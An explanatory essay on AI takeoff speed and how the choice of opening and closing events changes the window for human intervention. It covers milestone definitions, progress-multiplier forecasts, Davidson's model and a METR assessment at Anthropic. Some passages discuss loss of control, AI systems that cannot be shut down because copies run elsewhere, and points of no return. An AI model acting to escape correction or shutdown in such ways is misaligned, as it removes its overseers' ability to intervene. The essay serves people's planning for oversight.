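# Where the window for human intervention in AI takeoff opens and closes, and how the choice changes its length

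## What a window for intervention measures

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability, in some specified respect, to ability far beyond it. The idea rests on a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of AI research, that research produces better systems, and the better systems take over more of the work. If the loop compressed years of advances into months or less, researchers would call it an intelligence explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group of academics and AI company staff, judge from preliminary evidence that one is possible. They also list factors that could weaken the loop, including a shortage of computing power for experiments and the tendency of good ideas to get harder to find.

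The length of takeoff matters because it limits what people could do during it. Chan and colleagues point out that a fast takeoff leaves less time to coordinate on slowing or forgoing a dangerous technology and to build defenses. Some defenses can't speed up much. AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally fast, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to recipients one at a time.

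Decisions have the same problem. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill (2025) imagines the last century running ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and far riskier. The speedup causes trouble because some things, including human thought and institutional schedules, keep their old pace. If everything sped up together, the same events would just happen sooner. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, has to announce an advisory committee meeting at least 15 days ahead.

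None of this depends on when takeoff begins. Forecasters use "timelines" for how long AI will take to reach some level, and "takeoff" for what follows. Someone may expect human-level AI to be decades away and still think the climb from there would take days. But timelines and takeoff speed may be correlated. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model from a group of AI forecasters, simulated futures with shorter timelines also tend to have faster takeoffs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, isn't sure the link is right, because a later start would leave more computing power available, which might make takeoff extremely fast.

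### The older measure, by clock time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known classification of takeoffs in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his definition, takeoff starts when a machine matches an ordinary human adult in general reasoning and ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists the classes by duration. The right-hand column below gives Bostrom's view of what people could do in each.

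| Class | Duration | Room for a response |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes to days | Almost none, beyond setting off preparations already in place |
| Moderate | Months to years | Some use of existing systems, but no time to build new ones |
| Slow | Decades to centuries | Time to try policies in turn, train experts and negotiate treaties |

The classes leave out takeoffs that last a few weeks, and they are very wide. A takeoff of two months and one of five years both count as moderate, though a legislature could do far more in five years. Bostrom thought the slow class improbable. Critics such as the economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single project could so quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world.

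*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an expert survey from the same years that used similar endpoints. Respondents assumed that human-level machine intelligence existed and estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions soon afterwards. The median estimate was 10 percent within two years and 75 percent within thirty.

Both endpoints in this older usage are imprecise. AI systems are already far above people at some tasks and below them at others, so "human level" doesn't identify a date. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) avoids the problem by defining takeoff as the move between two unspecified levels of capability, from a lower level, A, to a much higher and riskier level, B. It also separates features that the word "takeoff" tends to combine. The move from A to B could be fast without leaving any one company or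 country far ahead of the others, and it could be fast for reasons other than AI improving AI.

An argument can leave the endpoints unspecified, but a forecaster has to choose them, and the choice matters more as the event gets closer. The blog Planned Obsolescence warns that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition of "powerful AI" can easily double or triple the median forecast. In a short takeoff, moving one endpoint by six months may likewise halve the total length.

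### From a period to a window

A period of fast progress, even one of known length, isn't yet a window for intervention. The intervention window is the time between a chosen opening event and a chosen closing event during which people could still change the outcome:

W = T(end) − T(start)

Here T(start) is the date of the opening event and T(end) is the date of the closing event. Choosing a different event for either changes W, even if AI progress stays the same. W is negative if the closing event happens first. For example, if the window opens when a government learns that a company has automated its research and closes when the company automates it, a government that learns afterwards has no window.

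The opening and closing dates are both uncertain, so a forecast gives a spread of possible dates for each. Subtracting the median opening date from the median closing date can misstate the median length of the window. Suppose there are three equally likely futures, with invented windows of 2027 to 2033, 2028 to 2029, and 2030 to 2031. The median opening is 2028 and the median closing is 2031, three years apart. But the windows last six years, one year and one year, so the median length is one year.

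W is a useful measure only if someone can act during the window. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain further AI development if they came to believe it posed unacceptable risks. On this view, a government that sees no reason to intervene still has a window as long as it keeps the ability to do so.

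That actor also needs something it can do. Barnett's example is control over chips. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized processors, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers that inspectors could monitor. Running the finished model takes only a single cluster of a few processors. Limiting training is therefore a strong measure before a dangerous model exists and a much weaker one afterwards.

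Every measure also has a lead time L, the time from its first step to its completion. People who wait for the opening event before starting a measure can finish it only if L is shorter than W. A treaty that needs two years of negotiation cannot be finished in a one-year window unless the negotiators started early. Chan and colleagues therefore conclude that governments should prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

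Finally, people must still be able to change the outcome, and a working off switch doesn't guarantee that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways civilization could fail, defines effective control as the practical ability of people and institutions to detect, locate and interrupt dangerous processes. Operators might shut down one system while other copies run elsewhere, or hesitate because essential services depend on it. The analysis also distinguishes preventing a catastrophe from limiting one already under way. The chance to prevent one will normally run out first.

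### Milestones and the progress multiplier

To put dates on any of this, forecasters need milestones, meaning defined events such as a level of AI ability. One set recurs across recent work. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, drew up the first version for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of the near future, and the AI Futures Project revised it in December 2025. From the lowest rung up:

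- An automated coder (AC) can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff.
- A superhuman coder (SC), the higher bar in the original version, does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but much faster and in many copies.
- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research, so that human researchers become unnecessary for it.
- A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher.
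- A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work.
- An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The forecasters also use simpler tests based on what a company would choose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) places AC at the point where the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places SAR roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

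The milestones up to SIAR concern only AI research, while TED-AI and ASI cover all cognitive work. The AI Futures Project says its model translates the first kind of ability into the second very roughly. Some milestones may also coincide. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman researcher, since people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate.

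Forecasters also disagree about which milestones mark the start and end of takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure it from SC to ASI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how countries might verify a deal to hold AI back, measures it from AC to TED-AI. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, takeoff begins only at SAR and continues to ASI and beyond. The period between automated coding and automated research is therefore part of takeoff in *Agreements Have a Clock* but comes before it in METR's note.

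Forecasters use the progress multiplier to estimate how long AI will take to get from one capability milestone to the next. The multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone, given roughly the same supply of computing power. At a multiplier of 5, one week brings as much progress as five weeks of work by human researchers alone. "Software" here means the algorithms and data that turn computing power into ability. The AI Futures Project now calls the multiplier "AI R&D uplift".

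Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long humans alone would need for each step, then use the multiplier to shorten that time. If a step would take human researchers five years, a steady multiplier of 5 cuts it to one year. But the multiplier is likely to rise during the step, because the systems doing the research keep improving. Suppose it is 5 for the first six months, when the systems do two and a half years' worth of work, and then jumps to 10. The remaining two and a half years' worth takes three months, so the whole step takes nine months.

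A multiplier of 5 is a much bigger change than a fivefold increase in coding speed. If a team spends half its week writing code and half waiting for experiments to run, instant coding would only double its pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland likewise expect that even if coding went about a hundred times faster, research as a whole would speed up far less, because people would still have to wait for experiments and discuss the results.

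### Capability, knowledge and power

Every rung on the ladder is a capability event, which concerns what some AI system can do. A knowledge event concerns who is aware of that ability, such as the developer's staff, a government or the public. A power event concerns who can still decide what happens next. The AI commentator Mowshowitz makes a similar division in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), which lists different things people mean by "time until". Some mean the time until a system has a given ability or affects the physical world. Others mean the time until AI runs AI research with humans functionally out of the loop, until human decisions no longer matter in practice, or until AIs are visibly in charge.

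Outsiders' knowledge of AI capabilities lags behind the capabilities themselves because AI companies use their newest systems internally first. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside being able to see it. Watching the wider world for signs may not help much either. Sarma (2017) stresses in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that takeoff speed refers to how fast the AI's intelligence changes, which may differ from how fast people see the world around them change.

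People can lose the power to intervene before AI becomes superintelligent. On Barnett's account, governments could lose the ability to restrain AI because chips had spread too widely, or because training had become so efficient that a small hidden cluster would be enough. People can also keep some power to intervene after AI passes a milestone. Chan and colleagues note that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much at first, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time, and people may still have choices to make in that interval.

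Forecasters predict AI capability because they can count computing power and researchers, track test scores, and extend the trends. Nobody has a comparable trend line for a government's authority over an AI company. But people who worry about catastrophe care about power. The outcome would still be open with an artificial superintelligence that its operators could correct or shut down, but it might not be with a weaker system that nobody could shut down. Using a capability forecast to estimate the length of the window therefore requires an assumption about how capability relates to power, which people often leave unstated.

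Similar confusions already affect forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. Some predict technical capability, while others predict its deployment or the transformation of society. The report cites a survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. But people who share a definition, have similar training and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

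Some writers on takeoff open the window when AI can do all the coding in AI research. Others open it earlier, when AI does a substantial part of the research itself, and still others open it when governments or the public become aware of what is happening. Many close it at a capability milestone, either the superhuman AI researcher or superintelligence. Others close it at a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world if it chose to, or at loss of control, when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the AI systems that matter. Some prefer the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome in practice. That point may pass before anyone sees a takeover.

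## Opening the window when AI can do all the coding

The most detailed public forecasts measure takeoff from the point when AI can do all the coding in AI research. This starting point needs justification because coding is only part of the work. A company whose AI wrote all its code would still need people to decide what to test and to interpret the results.

### Why coding might mark the start

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI software research into experiment selection and experiment implementation. Selection means coming up with ideas, ranking them and interpreting results, and forecasters call skill at it "research taste". Implementation means writing the code, then running and monitoring the experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master implementation first, because companies have plenty of code to train on and because tests can check a program faster than anyone can judge how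 much a piece of research contributes to its field.

Researchers at Epoch, an institute that studies AI trends, have argued that AI research takes such a broad set of abilities that AI might automate it only after ordinary work. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that it takes broad abilities, but they still expect AI companies to automate their own research early, because the companies have a strong incentive and the relevant data, and the work is mostly mental.

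At this stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland picture elite human scientists managing large teams of AI agents that quickly carry out the scientists' plans. This division of labor matters for intervention because, although research has sped up, people still choose its direction and could choose to stop. Once AI can also choose the direction, a company no longer needs people to continue the research.

In principle, a company could also tell when it had reached this point. The test for an automated coder (AC) is whether the leading company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI coding tools, and managers could form a view on that. They could also track progress toward AC through coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues extrapolated uplift minus one, the extra speed that AI adds. Kokotajlo's median estimates were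 an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling of the extra speed every five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. On these estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That puts AC in May 2028.

An uplift of 20 is plausible for a system that only has to match human coders, because by the time AI can handle the last and hardest coding tasks, it will probably do most of the others much faster than people can.

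The AI Futures Project's model gives another reason to open the window here. It uses the same equations throughout, but different quantities drive its results before and after AC. Before AC, the original version relies mainly on time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete. After AC, time horizon keeps growing but hardly matters. Better coding helps less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments, so further acceleration has to come mostly from better research taste.

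A model can set a sharp starting point for a change that is gradual in reality. Mowshowitz grants that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, has no single starting moment, but still finds it useful to name a point at which the process has clearly begun in earnest, with people increasingly out of the loop and each advance speeding up the next. Full coding automation is a reasonable candidate for that point, though people might not be far enough out of the loop until somewhat later.

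### The 2025 takeoff forecast, step by step

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast assumes that the first superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027, as in the AI 2027 scenario, and estimates how long the later milestones would take. It leaves out growth in the computing power used for training, so all the progress comes from better software.

Each gap between milestones has an estimated range for how long humans alone would take to cross it, and an estimated progress multiplier at its start and end. A simulation then draws many human-only times from these ranges and converts each to calendar time, taking into account that the multiplier rises along the way.

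| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (median, 80% range) | Date, given SC in March 2027 (median, 80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| SAR | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
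| ASI | 2,000 | | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the human-only time from SC to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by combining four possibilities. They give a 15 percent chance that the first SC is already a SAR or very nearly one, and a 25 percent chance that new training environments could close the gap without extra computing power, which would take people about two years. They give 30 percent each to a gap whose training would need much more computing power and to one that needs a scientific advance, such as AI that can learn from much less data. Either would take people about five years to close. They approximate the mixture as a 15 percent chance of no time at all and otherwise a median of four years.

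To arrive at the multiplier of 5 for SC, they estimate separately what a company could do with nearly free coding:

- It could put all its computing power behind one urgent project at a time, because the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished (1.5 to 3 times faster).
- It could redesign projects around smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could catch bugs before a run and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times).
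- It could test more things in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5 times).

They reduce these gains slightly because copies of one AI would share the same blind spots. The factors multiply to about 5.8, which they lower to 5 and call just a guess.

For SAR the same kind of calculation gave 417, which they rejected as too high, relying on surveys instead. If every researcher at the company worked 30 times faster, each would have a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thinking. They estimate this would cut progress to about 22 percent of what the extra speed would otherwise allow, for a net gain of about 7. They also include a factor of 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best one, then reduce the total for lost diversity, which gives 26. A separate calculation, based on interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies,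 gave 24.

The higher multipliers depend on how much research taste varies among people. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than average. The median answer was 6.25 times, with better taste alone accounting for about 3.25 times. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is two of these average-to-best jumps above the best human. Since 3.25 squared is about 10, they multiply 25 by 10 to get 250. For artificial superintelligence (ASI), they multiply by a further 8.

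One objection to these numbers is based on Amdahl's law, which describes how slow steps limit the speed of a whole process. The objection is that if AI can't speed up a task that takes a tenth of researchers' time, research can't go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the list of tasks isn't fixed. An AI with extraordinary research taste could choose much more informative experiments, so each hour spent on the slow task would yield more progress. Their reply works if AI's taste can go far beyond that of the best humans, which they believe but can't show directly.

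Their figure of 19 human-only years from SAR to SIAR is calculated as follows. They suppose that researchers have put in 10 years' worth of work by the time AI matches the company's median researcher, and need 5 more to reach SAR, so total effort grows by a factor of 1.5. The step from SAR to SIAR is twice as large, so effort has to grow by 1.5 squared, or 2.25, from 15 years' worth to about 34, which takes 19 more years. If the first step takes 10 years instead of 5, total effort doubles to 20 and then has to quadruple to 80, so the second step takes 60 years. Changes in the first guess are magnified in the second, which explains why the table's ranges become so wide.

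The last gap also includes the move from AI research to all other fields. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect many research skills to transfer, and they allow for a jump about half as large as the one from SAR to SIAR. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that people with longer forecasts dispute this step. They think AI would need data from those fields, which faster AI research wouldn't necessarily supply. If they're right, the window that coding automation opens could stay open far longer than Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast implies.

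A reader can check how the forecast turns years of human work into months. Suppose the multiplier rises exponentially with the share of the work completed. That is a simplification, since Kokotajlo and Lifland state that they interpolate exponentially but not whether they do so over the work or over time. A gap that needs H human-only years, with the multiplier going from m₁ to m₂, then takes

T = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

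From SC to SAR, H is 4 years and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25. The term in brackets is 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16 and ln 5 is about 1.6, so T is about 0.4 years. From SAR to SIAR, 19 years of work take about 0.3 years as the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. The final 95 years of work take 0.16 years as the multiplier rises from 250 to 2,000.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulated medians for the three gaps are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years. The first is lower than 0.4 because the gap is zero in 15 percent of the simulations, so the overall median is only about the 41st percentile of the rest. That percentile corresponds to roughly 3.4 human-only years and 0.34 calendar years, close to the published 0.3. At the 90th percentile, the formula gives 0.96 years and the simulation gives 0.95.

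The three median gaps add up to about nine months, but the table's median dates for SC and ASI are thirteen months apart, because one very slow gap is enough to delay ASI.

Four professional forecasters from FutureSearch also estimated the first gap, with a combined median of 0.55 years and a range from 0 to 2.1. Three of them gave a median of one year for SAR to SIAR. These estimates are roughly two and three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland's, respectively, but the window would still close before many governments could pass a law.

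### A lower bar and a slower takeoff

The AI Futures Model replaced this forecast in December 2025. It covers the whole path in three stages. In the first, which ends at AC, AI automates coding. In the second, which ends at SAR, AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human researcher. The third runs from SAR through superintelligence toward the limits of intelligence. The length of the second stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves.

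Takeoff is slower in the new model. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast implied that each doubling of AI's effect on research would take about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long if better research taste were the only source of progress. If the first doubling takes three months, six doublings take about nine months at a ratio of 0.7 and about two and a half years at 1.2. The new model's takeoffs are faster than the second figure suggests because it also includes growth in computing power and some continued gain from coding. The change from the earlier forecast came mostly from a new estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste, based on how fast AI systems have passed through the human range on other measures.

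With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26 percent chance that AI goes from AC to ASI in less than a year and a 43 percent chance that it takes less than three. Lifland raises these figures to 30 and 60 percent based on judgment. The model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which Lifland thinks would make slow takeoffs less likely. A company with huge amounts of AI labor could also shift toward research that needs less computing power.

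If people wait for AC before starting a measure that takes a year, and the window closes at ASI, they have about a 70 percent chance of finishing in time, according to Lifland's adjusted figures. For a measure that takes three years, the chance is 40 percent.

The starting point changed along with the model, and the two definitions differ in more than name:

- **Superhuman coder (2025).** With 5 percent of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers. On average, each agent would complete the coding tasks in AI research 30 times faster than the company's top coder. The agents would also need enough range to do the same for top coders with other specialties.
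- **Automated coder (December 2025).** With 5 percent of its computing power, the company could run AI coders that were as productive by themselves as its human coders would be without any AI. It could remove every human coder and keep the pace it would have had with human coders alone.

The AI Futures Project says AC has a "weaker efficiency requirement" than SC. Any AI that meets the SC definition should also meet the AC definition, so AC will normally come first.

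Suppose, with invented dates, that AC arrives in January 2028, SC in July 2028 and ASI in July 2029. The window to ASI lasts twelve months if it opens at SC and eighteen if it opens at AC. The longer window doesn't give anyone more time, because every system arrives on the same day in both cases. A government that could act only after July 2028 still has a year before ASI.

With Lifland's settings, the model's median date for AC was late 2030, while a single run with every setting at its median reached SC in December 2031. This suggests a gap of roughly a year between AC and SC, but it is only a guide because the two dates come from different procedures.

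The same effect shows up in the chances of a fast takeoff. The model gives a 38 percent chance that the time from SC to ASI is as short as the 2025 forecast's median of about a year. It gives a 26 percent chance of getting from AC to ASI in under a year. Both figures use the same person's settings, so at least part of the twelve-point difference must come from the choice of starting point. A separate 38 percent figure in the same post is the share of simulations in which better research taste alone makes each doubling faster than the last.

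Changing a milestone can also shrink a window. The AI Futures Project also lowered the bar for SAR, which no longer has to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous than the best researchers. The 2025 gap from SC to SAR therefore starts and ends at different events from the newer gap from AC to SAR.

Unlike the choice of where the window opens, a change in the pace of AI progress gives people more or less time. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65 percent of the AI 2027 pace. They calculated that if this rate continued, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent. A slower pace makes the window open later and last longer.

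Later changes to the forecasting model also affect the window's length. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to simulate the training runs that turn better algorithms into better models, which lowered the chance of very fast takeoffs. It also clarified that its forecasts assume development as fast as is technically possible. A forecast window is therefore the time people would have if nobody deliberately slowed development. If a government or company slowed it early in the window, the rest of the window would get longer.

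### Where the starting point is weak

The most direct problem with waiting for coding automation is the 15 percent chance that SC is already a SAR. In that case, anyone who waits but needs to act before AI can run research alone has no window. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest this could happen if great engineers and great scientists differ mainly in what they know, since an AI may already have both kinds of knowledge.

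Some newer evidence makes this more worrying. Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August 2026, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If that holds for research whose answers are harder to check, taste may not lag far behind coding. Those who put the window's close later can reply that even if the first gap disappears, the 2025 forecast's other two gaps have medians of 0.3 and 0.16 years, so about half a year would normally remain before ASI. Replacing SC with the lower AC bar also makes the opening event less likely to coincide with SAR, though it still could.

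Another objection is that AI may speed up research a great deal before it can do all the coding. In METR's alternative to the AI Futures Model, AI comes ever closer to automating all of AI research but never gets there, so there is no AC moment. The model also treats early research taste as continuous with the planning that coders already do. If AI handles a fraction f of the work almost instantly, human labor goes 1/(1 − f) times as far, which is 10 times at 90 percent automation and 100 times at 99 percent. Research output rises much less, since it also depends on computing power. With labor's exponent at 0.2, near the middle of METR's range, each tenfold gain in effective labor multiplies output by about 1.6. Going from 90 to 99 percent automation therefore raises output by the same proportion as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, so no point on the curve marks the opening of the window.

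METR deliberately chose a conservative limit of 100 percent. The AI Futures Project considers this unrealistic, because it would mean that people always do some important coding tasks better than AI. Its own curve has a default limit of 105 percent, so it crosses 100 at a definite level of ability. METR finds the 105 figure somewhat arbitrary. Whether AC is a definite event or just another point in a gradual increase therefore depends partly on the shape of the curve, which each side chose before it had data for the relevant range.

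The forecasters have also changed their minds about early speedups. The 2025 timelines model gave AI a large effect on research before SC. The December 2025 model gave it a much smaller one, partly because the forecasters had found a bug, and that change alone moved the forecast for SC back by about two years. Then, in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was already speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, which even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance. As recently as August, their median dates for AC had been at least a year away. Some of the speedup expected at the coding milestone had evidently come before it. In the milestone's defense, 1.7 is still well short of the multiplier of 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland attached to SC, and most of the forecast compression comes after that.

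A company may also have trouble recognizing when AI can do all the coding. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Estimates derived from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 curve was more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. A company that relied on benchmark scores could announce full coding automation well before achieving it.

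Uplift is hard to measure too. For early 2026, the forecasters were weighing two estimates. A METR trial found coding speedups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought too low because enthusiastic AI users were less likely to take part. In a survey of Anthropic employees, the average answer was 4 times. The AC test avoids benchmarks by asking whether a company would rather give up its engineers or its AI tools. But companies can keep both, so they never have to find out which they would choose.

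Forecasts of the milestone's date have also been unstable. Kokotajlo's median for AC was late 2029 at the start of 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028 in April, and by August it was November 2027. Lifland's median in August was January 2030 and Halstead's was January 2029. METR calculated that changing one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters, which sets whether each doubling of time horizon comes more easily than the last, could move AC from 2028 to 2049. This instability does less harm to a plan that starts when the milestone is reached than to one that starts on a forecast date, provided someone can tell when it has been reached.

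These forecasts rest largely on judgment. Kokotajlo and Lifland added a notice saying so in December 2025, explaining that the evidence is too thin to extrapolate from conclusively. One of their surveys had eight respondents and another had five. The simulation also treats the multipliers as exact, although the authors' range for the figure at SAR ran from about 8 to 139. Under the formula above, halving every multiplier would double every gap, so the 0.4 years from SC to SAR would become 0.8.

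The newer model relies on judgment to adjust its results as well as to set its inputs. Halstead imposes a minimum takeoff of six months on a quarter of the simulations, to allow for unforeseen delays, and a maximum of two, five or ten years on many simulations, to allow for automated chip production. Kokotajlo considers the model the best available but trusts it less for the speed of takeoff than for the date of AC.

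The forecasters have some support for the opening date. In August 2026 they estimated when AC would arrive in three ways, from time horizon, coding uplift and AI company revenue, and got similar answers. They admit that they may have unconsciously chosen settings to suit their existing views. The estimates also cover only when the window opens. Its length depends mostly on how fast research taste improves after AC, and the forecasters had much less evidence about that. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected that 2026 would bring little evidence about takeoff speed, and that arguments over how to model it would matter more than measurements.

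## Opening the window when AI does part of the research

If AI speeds up research gradually, a window that opens only at full coding automation excludes the period when people could act most easily.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the progress multiplier is 2 and doubles every nine months. After about a year it reaches 5, the value Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for the superhuman coder. If takeoff starts at 5, it excludes that whole year, during which the company makes a little over three years' worth of progress at the pace it would have without AI.

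Acting is easier during that year because AI advances less while institutions deliberate. If a bill takes six months to pass, AI makes one year of ordinary progress in that time at a multiplier of 2 and five years at a multiplier of 10. The company also still needs its human researchers, who can object, resign or warn outsiders.

An early start matters most for slow measures. On Lifland's adjusted figures, a three-year measure has a 40 percent chance of finishing before superintelligence if it begins when the automated coder (AC) arrives, and about a 70 percent chance if it begins two years earlier. But nobody can be sure when AC is two years away, so people who want to start early need to act on an observable event that comes before AC.

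### From 20 percent of tasks to 100 percent

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a measure of this kind in 2023. His takeoff starts when AI could readily do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, weighted by their economic value in 2022. It ends when AI could readily do all of them as well as a human professional. Because he measures ability, takeoff can start before most employers have begun to use the AI.

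To estimate how long this would take, Davidson used "effective compute", the computing power that goes into training a model, adjusted for better algorithms. His best guess was that training AI able to do every task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20 percent of them. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold each year between those two points, and possibly a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold gap would take almost six years to close at fivefold annual growth, and two years at a hundredfold.

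The size of the gap is very uncertain. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and Davidson estimated that training a model three times larger takes about ten times the computation. If chimpanzees couldn't do even 20 percent of human tasks, the gap might be closer to tenfold than 10,000-fold. But AI's strengths differ from people's. Davidson noted that language models looked likely to master some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less training computation than others, so AI might do the easiest fifth of the world's work long before it can do the hardest.

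He gave the following odds, assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100. The lower row covers a different interval, from AI that could do 20 percent of AI research tasks to AI that could do all of them.

| Takeoff from 20% to 100% of tasks in | Under 3 months | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world economy | 10% | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| AI research | not given | 10% | 30% | 70% |

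Davidson warned that these probabilities weren't robust, especially the one for under three months. They also depend on how much computation human-level AI needs. His median was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. Lowering the median to about 10^31 raised his chance of an economy-wide takeoff in under a year from 25 to 40 percent, and in under three years from 50 to 70 percent. Expecting human-level AI soon is therefore a reason to favor the higher probabilities of a fast takeoff, since an early arrival would mean that less computation was enough.

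The two rows start from different events. Doing a fifth of the world's cognitive work would require AI to handle a good share of what lawyers, teachers, managers and salespeople do, while doing a fifth of AI research mostly requires writing code, running experiments and analyzing results. Davidson thought that features such as plentiful training data and easily checked answers make a task easier to automate, and Kokotajlo and Lifland later pointed to the same features in coding. Davidson also expected regulation to hold AI companies back less in their own research than elsewhere.

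He guessed that when AI could do 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks, it would already be doing at least 20 percent of AI research, and perhaps 40 percent. Progress would by then be about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as without AI. His economy-wide takeoffs are shorter because they start when AI research is already moving quickly. A window measured from AI research opens earlier and probably lasts longer.

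AI's economic impact is also a poor indicator of when the window opens. Davidson estimated about a 15 percent chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy by the time some AI could disempower humanity. Companies might prefer to keep improving their best systems instead of selling them, and businesses can take years to adopt what they buy.

### What METR found at Anthropic

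For three years there was little data for Davidson's measure. Then, between August 12 and October 29, 2026, staff from METR worked inside Anthropic, a leading AI company, to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

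METR's main measurement used Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale so that researchers can compare models over time. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The measurement included models that Anthropic was using internally but hadn't released. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 and made it easier to tell a lasting change of pace from a single jump.

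Based on this and other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the team shared this judgment.

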